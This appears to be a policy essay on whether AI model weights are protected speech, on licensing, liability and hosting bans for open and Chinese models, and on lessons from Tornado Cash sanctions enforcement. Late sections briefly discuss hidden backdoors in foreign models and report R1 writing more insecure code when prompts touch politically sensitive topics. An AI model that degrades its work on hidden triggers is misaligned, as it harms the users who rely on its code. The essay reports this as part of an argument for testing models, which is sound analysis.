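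Langvardt reads *Bernstein* and *Junger* as rejecting only the extreme claim that code is never speech. On this view, a rule about what financial software must do affects expression only incidentally, so it gets intermediate scrutiny and almost certainly survives. Langvardt also objects to treating DeFi projects as pure code, because their founders and investors often hold enough tokens to control the votes and collect much of the profit, as large shareholders do in a company.

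Langvardt gives the better account of what courts do, but part of the argument does not carry over to AI. Langvardt notes that the government has never shown any interest in stopping people from distributing the source code of crypto products, and finds it hard to imagine why it would. Some officials do want to stop the distribution of open-weight models, and their proposals look more like the export rules in *Bernstein* than like a rule for running an exchange.

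### Numbers that nobody can read

Rozenshtein argues that publishing weights is generally not speech. People use source code to explain ideas to each other, but weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read. Their purpose is to direct a computer, which makes them more like object code. People can learn about a model by examining its weights, but Rozenshtein does not think this makes publishing them speech, because by that reasoning everything would be speech about itself. He quotes the law professor Orin Kerr, who pointed out that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand someone the lock.

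He allows for some exceptions. Someone might publish weights as a protest against AI regulation, and a court would then treat the release much as the Supreme Court treated O'Brien's burning of his draft card. Restricting weights could also violate the rights of people who want to use the model. The government could not ban the sale of a video game, for example, even though nobody reads the game's object code. Rozenshtein discounted users' rights in 2024 because most people used hosted models. That reason is weaker now that open-weight models are "surging in popularity" (Vagle 2026, *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*).

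Mark and Scher, who work at organizations concerned with AI safety, reach a similar conclusion by considering the parts of a model separately. They argue that the algorithms for training and running it are probably speech, because people write, read and discuss them, but that the weights probably are not. The text the model produces is probably speech too, as an amplified form of the user's own.

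The government could therefore find it harder to suppress a paper on how to train a dangerous model than to stop a company from releasing one. Classifying the research would be a prior restraint like the one in the Pentagon Papers case, and Mark and Scher concede that no clear precedent allows such a restraint on the basis of a speculative risk, even an existential one. The difference makes some sense, because a reader has to understand a paper and do a great deal of work before it becomes dangerous, while using a finished model takes only a computer.

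The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represented Bernstein, disagrees. It argues that free expression depends on access to tools, and that the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models raised the same concerns as the old encryption rules. It accepts that real cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited rules. EFF makes the 1990s victories sound more secure than they were, given what happened to the *Bernstein* opinion, but its complaint that the government acted without clear standards is strong. The judges made the same complaint in *Bernstein*, and it would be a good reason to distrust the controls even if weights were not speech.

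Other groups make broader claims. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) says that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both publishing and using open models. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) relies partly on rights to information and editorial control. An essay in Lawfare argues that language models have a claim to be "pure speech", protected by strict scrutiny, because they model expressive activity.

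It is hard to say whose speech a model's output would be. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion that the user and everyone at OpenAI might reject. This is a good answer to a developer who claims to be speaking through a model, but a weaker one to users, because the First Amendment also protects people who want to read. The essay does not claim that weights and outputs fall entirely outside the First Amendment.

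### What courts decided in 2026

No American court appears to have ruled on whether weights are speech as of early December 2026. The closest decision is *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), which concerned a New Jersey law that makes it a crime to give files for 3D-printing a gun to people who are not licensed manufacturers. Defense Distributed challenged the law, and the Third Circuit ruled against the company in February. The court accepted that code can be protected speech but said the company had not given enough facts to show that its own code was expressive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026).

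The Third Circuit told judges to consider five things: whether the code is source or object code, how people use it, whether it passes between humans or from a human to a machine, what its purpose is, and what, if anything, it communicates. Most of these factors would count against treating weights as protected speech. A releaser's best chance would be to show that some researchers study the numbers to learn how a model works, and that others publish altered weights so that colleagues can check a result. A university that released a small model for such research would have a much better case than a company that released a large one to attract customers.

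Van Valkenburgh and Pieper object that the Third Circuit asked how expressive the code was before deciding whether the First Amendment applied. In their view, publishing any information is speech, and courts should consider the government's reasons for restricting it only after accepting that the First Amendment applies. Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court in August to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". If the Court took the case and ruled that it does, developers could try to extend the ruling to weights, though they would still have to argue that weights are communicative.

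Two other rulings involved AI companies but did not address the status of weights. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reported that a judge found California could probably require developers to disclose facts about their training data, because the law compels only commercial speech. xAI has appealed. If the ruling stands, it will help states defend the transparency reports that laws like SB 53 require. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California held that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's First Amendment rights by blacklisting it, according to Tech Brew's *Anthropic fought the US government and won*. Lin was protecting the company's freedom to criticize the government, which does not depend on whether it trains models.

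### A licence before release

Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. If weights are not speech, this requirement is ordinary product regulation, like drug approval, and a court would probably uphold it. If they are speech, the requirement is a prior restraint, but courts allow some licensing of speech. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that such a scheme needs: clear standards, a prompt decision, court review, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme for weights, whether or not weights are speech. This is good advice because the safeguards would make the scheme fairer.

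A licensing scheme for publishing model weights would have a reasonable chance of surviving a First Amendment challenge if it gave an agency 60 days to decide whether a model, with its safeguards removed, would substantially help an amateur make a dangerous virus, and required the agency to defend any refusal in court. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic would be much harder to defend if it had covered speech, because Commerce acted by private letter, without a published standard or a deadline, under a statute that exempts its decisions from the usual court review.

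A court might apply strict scrutiny even to the better scheme, because a test of whether a model will explain how to make a virus depends on content, unlike a threshold based on computing power. Mark and Scher think the government could still win. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts. That precedent supports the government less than it appears to, because those Americans wanted to work directly with the groups, whereas someone releasing a model publishes it to everyone.

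### Liability after harm

A lawsuit against whoever released a model, filed after someone has used it to cause harm, is not a prior restraint, but the First Amendment can still limit damages, as it does in libel cases. The amendment offers little protection to a publisher who meant to help criminals. In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), relatives of three murder victims sued the publisher of *Hit Man*, a manual that the killer followed. The publisher conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to assist criminals, and the Fourth Circuit let the suit proceed. A company that advertised its model to fraudsters would be in a similar position, even if weights were speech.

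Negligence is harder. Courts have usually refused to hold authors liable when information in a book is wrong or a reader misuses it, as with the mushroom guide, because authors would otherwise avoid useful subjects. A careless releaser could rely on those decisions if weights are speech, but is more like the maker of any other tool if they are instructions for a machine. Whether weights are speech therefore matters most to victims who can prove that a releaser was careless but not that it wanted to help the criminal.

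### A ban on hosting a named foreign model

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work after publication if they target the right chokepoints, and large hosting companies are an obvious candidate. If Congress barred American companies from hosting Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the model's American users could object on First Amendment grounds. Moonshot could not, because foreign companies acting abroad have no First Amendment rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled for the recipients of foreign mail, striking down a law that made people send in a card before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

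The government would respond by citing the TikTok decision of January 2025. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law, mainly because the app could give China access to data about some 170 million Americans. That reasoning would support a ban on Moonshot's hosted service. It applies poorly to published weights, because an American company can run Kimi K3 on its own servers without sending any data to China.

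Hidden backdoors would be a better justification for a ban. The concern is unrelated to the ideas in a model's answers, so intermediate scrutiny would probably apply, and the dispute would be over whether a complete ban restricts far more than it needs to. An exception for researchers would help the government defend the ban, since researchers have to run a model to look for backdoors in it. A rule limited to hospitals, power companies and defense contractors would be even easier to defend.

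The ban would be most vulnerable in court if its supporters objected to what the model says. Mark and Scher note that DeepSeek's R1 changes the subject when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests, and it would be natural for a senator to bring this up. A court could then conclude that Congress was targeting the content of the answers, and apply strict scrutiny. Congress had a similar worry that China might secretly influence what Americans saw on TikTok. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law because of concerns about data collection, and did not decide whether the worry about content would have been enough to justify it.

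## What enforcement changed in practice, and which intermediaries it could reach in AI

Even if courts upheld a ban on hosting a model, it would work only if hosts obeyed it and users couldn't get the model elsewhere. The Tornado Cash sanctions are a good test of this. For more than two and a half years, they covered software that nobody could shut down, and because Ethereum's ledger is public, researchers could count how many people kept using it.

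### Deposits fell, but the pools did not empty

*Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives the most careful count. It compares activity in the four ether pools before the sanctions, starting in January 2020, with activity after them, through December 2023. Average weekly deposits fell from 1,184 to 307, and withdrawals from 1,093 to 341. The number of new addresses making deposits fell by about three quarters. TORN, the mixer's governance token, lost 60% of its value in a few days.

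*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) found that activity on the mixer Tornado Cash fell by more than 90% within a month of the sanctions on each of three blockchains. Cryptocurrency prices had also slumped that year, but the fall was too sudden for the slump to explain most of it. It is harder to say how much was due to the sanctions and how much to the arrest of Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev, whom Dutch police detained two days after the announcement. The sanctions also hit all four pools at once, so the study has no unsanctioned pool for comparison.

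The amount of money left in the pools also matters, because each user hides among the other deposits. Brownworth and colleagues found that money came back after an initial rush to withdraw, and that every pool except the largest, for deposits of 100 ether, held more on average after the sanctions than before. This comparison overstates how well the pools held up, because the "before" average includes early 2020, when the pools were filling up from almost nothing, and the one exception, the 100-ether pool, holds most of the money.

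Cristodaro and colleagues report nearly the opposite. They write that the Ethereum pools had held more than 200,000 ether, lost over two thirds of it within 18 months, and kept shrinking. But subtracting withdrawals from deposits in their own data leaves about 148,000 ether in the pools in June 2025, roughly a quarter less than 200,000. The pools probably shrank, but by much less than the paper suggests.

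The paper's data, which end three months after Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, show no revival in use. By early December 2026, the four pools held about $444 million, according to CoinLab's *EF warns BN254 is insecure, urges Tornado Cash users to exit* (2026). At that week's ether price of around $1,450, that is about 300,000 ether, twice the June 2025 figure. Some of it may be stolen, since at least one large thief was moving money into the mixer in November.

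That money may soon leave again for a reason unrelated to the law. The Ethereum Foundation has warned that a cryptographic system used by Tornado Cash is vulnerable to attacks from today's computers, and has urged users to withdraw (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Nobody can update the pools, so each user has to withdraw their own deposit.

### Which companies complied

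Much of the fall in use happened because companies around the pools stopped dealing with them. GitHub, the code-hosting site, took down the project's code and suspended the developers' accounts on the day of the announcement. Infura and Alchemy, which pass many wallets' requests on to Ethereum, blocked requests to the mixer. Circle, which issues the dollar token USDC, froze about $75,000 of it at sanctioned addresses. The mixer's main websites went offline, and some exchanges began blocking transactions involving its addresses, as Brownworth and colleagues note.

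Some of these companies did more than the law required. Researchers lost the main public copy of the code for about six weeks, although studying it was never illegal. GitHub restored it in September 2022, after OFAC explained that Americans could still read and discuss it. Aave's website briefly locked out some well-known people, including the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, because a prankster had sent them small amounts of ether from the mixer. Lawful users outside the United States could mostly keep using the pools, but they had less privacy because the number of new deposits they could hide among fell from nearly 1,200 a week to about 300.

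### One willing builder was enough

A transaction also has to get into a block, and several parties can refuse it before then. Companies called builders choose transactions and assemble them into blocks. Relays pass the blocks to a validator with their contents hidden, and the validator picks one. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds.

After the sanctions, some large relays began refusing blocks that contained transactions from sanctioned addresses. By mid-October 2022, more than half of new blocks seemed to be leaving these transactions out, according to Haig's *More Than Half of Ethereum Network is Excluding U.S.-Sanctioned Wallets*. The share reached about 80% in November and later fell to 27%, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*. The filters were mostly reliable, but *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that Flashbots, then a leading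 relay, took two days to update its own list after OFAC listed new addresses on November 8, 2022.

An 80% refusal rate delayed sanctioned transactions but didn't keep them off the ledger. If four blocks in five leave a transaction out, it gets into one after about a minute on average. The actual delays were shorter. Sanctioned transactions took about 85% longer to get onto the ledger, which Brownworth and colleagues describe as a matter of seconds.

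Validators that were filtering out sanctioned transactions could also have refused to build on anyone else's blocks. Martin Köppelmann, co-founder of the blockchain company Gnosis, pointed out in October 2022 that this would eventually produce a chain with no sanctioned transactions. Brownworth and colleagues saw no sign that anyone tried it.

In late August 2023, builders responsible for 89% of blocks abruptly stopped including the mixer's transactions. Brownworth and colleagues attribute this to Judge Pitman's ruling of August 17, which upheld the sanctions and made the law clearer. That is plausible, but the indictment of Roman Storm, unsealed six days after the ruling, could have frightened builders at least as much.

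From then until the data end in December, Titan Builder, a company making only about a tenth of all blocks, handled nearly all the Tornado Cash transactions that went through the large builders. The study calls Ethereum's resistance to censorship fragile for this reason, which was true at the time. But refusing Tornado Cash transactions didn't give the other builders a lasting advantage. On one day in late August 2026, Titan built 54% of the blocks that MEV Watch, a site that tracks filtering, attributed to builders. Relays that the site classes as OFAC-filtering still made about 39% of deliveries that day, although Tornado Cash was no longer on the sanctions list.

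It is less clear why the largest validators kept accepting Titan's blocks. *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?*, a 2025 Liberty Street Economics article by two of the study's researchers, reports that blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions paid 15 to 23% less in fees than other blocks. It concludes that large validators accepted them because they value resistance to censorship for its own sake, not for financial reasons. The evidence does not establish that motive, because a validator that simply took the best offer available at each moment, without considering Tornado Cash, would have accepted the same blocks. Some other validators never accepted one, so refusing was evidently not difficult.

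### Where a model passes through other hands

Every Tornado Cash transaction needed a block builder willing to include it, but a person who wants a model's weights only has to find a willing website once. If the model is large, they may then need another company's machines for as long as they use it. Companies that provide these machines can therefore be much more useful to an authority than websites that host weights.

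| | What can it see? | What can it stop? | What is left once copies have spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model repository** | Uploads, and the accounts that ask for restricted models | New downloads from its own site | Earlier downloads and copies on other sites |
| **Cloud host** | Its customers, and their prompts if it runs the model for them | Its own hosted version, and the accounts of abusers it finds | Other clouds, including foreign ones, and privately owned machines |
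| **Application maker** | What its users ask for | Use of the model inside its product | Rival products, and the model itself |
| **Payment service** | Who pays whom | Card payments for access | Free copies, and sellers who take cryptocurrency |
| **Chip supplier** | Who buys its chips | Future sales | Chips already sold, and models that run on ordinary computers |

A cloud host that only rents out machines knows who is paying and how many chips they use. But it may not know which model is running, and customers with trade secrets would object if it checked.

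Application makers are the closest match to the Tornado Cash website. The coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have both integrated models from Z.ai, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. Either company could quickly switch to a different model, and most of its customers would probably stay because they came for the tool. A ban aimed at applications could therefore change what most people use without removing any copies of the weights, but it would do little to stop criminals, who can run the model directly.

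### How repositories moderate models

Repositories were making decisions about dangerous models before any government asked them to. In the summer of 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the message board 4chan. He let the model, GPT-4chan, post there over 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that the company had no content policy that covered the case. After three days, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticized the experiment but suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors try it or deploy it with one click. The staff eventually blocked access to it completely.

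One user objected that "a model is a tool", and that makes models hard to moderate. A moderator can read a hateful post and decide whether to delete it, but moderating a file of weights means judging what strangers might do with it, based on its description, its training data and some sample outputs. GPT-4chan was an easy case because of what Kilcher had trained it on, though even it had a respectable use in research on detecting hate speech.

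Gorwa and Veale found that repositories use a mix of methods, including licences that forbid certain uses, restrictions on who can download a model, automated moderation and public discussion of their policies. Hugging Face, for example, now has a content policy and lets uploaders require people to request access and share their contact details. The uploader then has a list of who downloaded the file, which could help after an incident. But people can lie in their requests or get the file from someone who already has it.

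Civitai, a site for image-generating models, had long had a problem with users making sexual images of real people without their consent. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models designed to imitate real people. Within about two months, users had uploaded some 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. The pressure had removed a whole category of models from the best-known site, which no legislature had managed, and casual users would have had more trouble finding them, but the files were still available.

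A takedown is most effective in the first hours, before many people have a copy, and against models made for one harmful purpose. A repository can do little about a general-purpose model that companies worldwide already use, because it would have had to refuse to host the model before it became popular. Delangue's first suggestion, removing the one-click features, also deserves more credit than it got. It would have put off many of the people who had come for a joke, while leaving the file available to researchers.

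### Memory, chips and laptops

Tornado Cash ran on Ethereum's whole network of computers, but a model has to fit into the memory of the machine that runs it. Each parameter typically takes one or two bytes, or half a byte if the user accepts some loss of quality. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte, far more than any laptop has. It fits on a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together have about 1.4 terabytes of memory. Such a server costs several hundred thousand dollars. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 8 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop.

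Kimi K3 is a large model, so most people will use it through a company that owns or rents suitable machines, and a government can find that company. This gives enforcers an advantage they lacked with the mixer. But renting one server for an afternoon costs much less than buying a laptop, so a criminal who needs a powerful model for a single job can afford it and would look like any other small customer. Developers also keep improving small models, and a fraud ring that only needs persuasive text messages can already use one without renting a server.

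Hardware therefore gives an authority the most control over uses that need a large model, many copies of it, or a lot of running time, such as serving millions of customers or operating thousands of agents at once. Cloud companies are better placed than chip suppliers to exercise that control because their relationship with the customer continues. A chip supplier usually doesn't know what happens to a chip after selling it, and even the buyer's location can be misleading. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, has said Moonshot reached advanced American chips partly through clusters in Thailand. Congress is considering bills to tighten chip export controls and their enforcement, including the Chip Security Act, but export controls mainly affect models that have not yet been trained.

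### Should hosts guarantee Chinese models?

One of the proposals that Trump administration officials blocked in 2025 was a draft executive order on hosting Chinese models. It would have let American companies do so only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach, according to Axios.

The best argument for this is that customers tend to assume somebody has checked the models. Just Security reports that Microsoft is the only major cloud provider to have publicly claimed that it specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1. Microsoft's documentation now says that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves the safety evaluation to the customer. Microsoft is able to do that work, unlike a dental practice or a ten-person software firm, and it earns money each time such customers use the model.

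The security firm CrowdStrike found that R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on a subject the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. A customer who reviewed only a few samples of code written for ordinary prompts would probably miss the problem.

Nobody can guarantee that a large model is secure, whether it is Chinese or American. A host that had to insure its customers against flaws it can't detect would have to charge a great deal or, more likely, drop the model, in which case requiring the guarantee would in effect ban hosting it. Companies with their own servers could still download the same weights and run them without a cloud provider watching for abuse, and smaller companies might turn to a host abroad. Either could be less safe than the arrangement the order was meant to fix.

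It would also suit the American companies that sell closed models. A source told Axios that leading AI laboratories or their allies approach the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accuses the closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. Their commercial interest is a good reason to ask for published test results before acting on the security worries, though those worries may still be true.

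Just Security proposes starting with tests for backdoors, political slant, and how easily an attacker can take over an agent built on a model. The Commerce Department's standards agency would work on these tests with American developers. Cloud hosts and coding platforms would adopt the standards voluntarily, federal buyers would then require them, and the results could later justify restrictions on particular models. Just Security estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year. The voluntary stage is the weak point, because a host that expects a popular model to fail has little reason to test it.

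Liability could fill that gap if it were narrower than in the White House draft. A host would be liable for a breach only if the standard tests would have predicted it and the host had skipped them or hidden a bad result from its customers. The same rule should cover American models, since a data leak harms customers wherever the model came from.

Kimi K3's licence helps identify the companies that such a rule should cover. Any company with more than $20 million in annual revenue must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model. Just Security warns that customers might never see the terms of these agreements, but a regulator could reasonably ask for them. These companies are also the hosts that can best afford to test the model. Unlike the people who downloaded it, they have a contract with its developer that the government can find and, if necessary, forbid.
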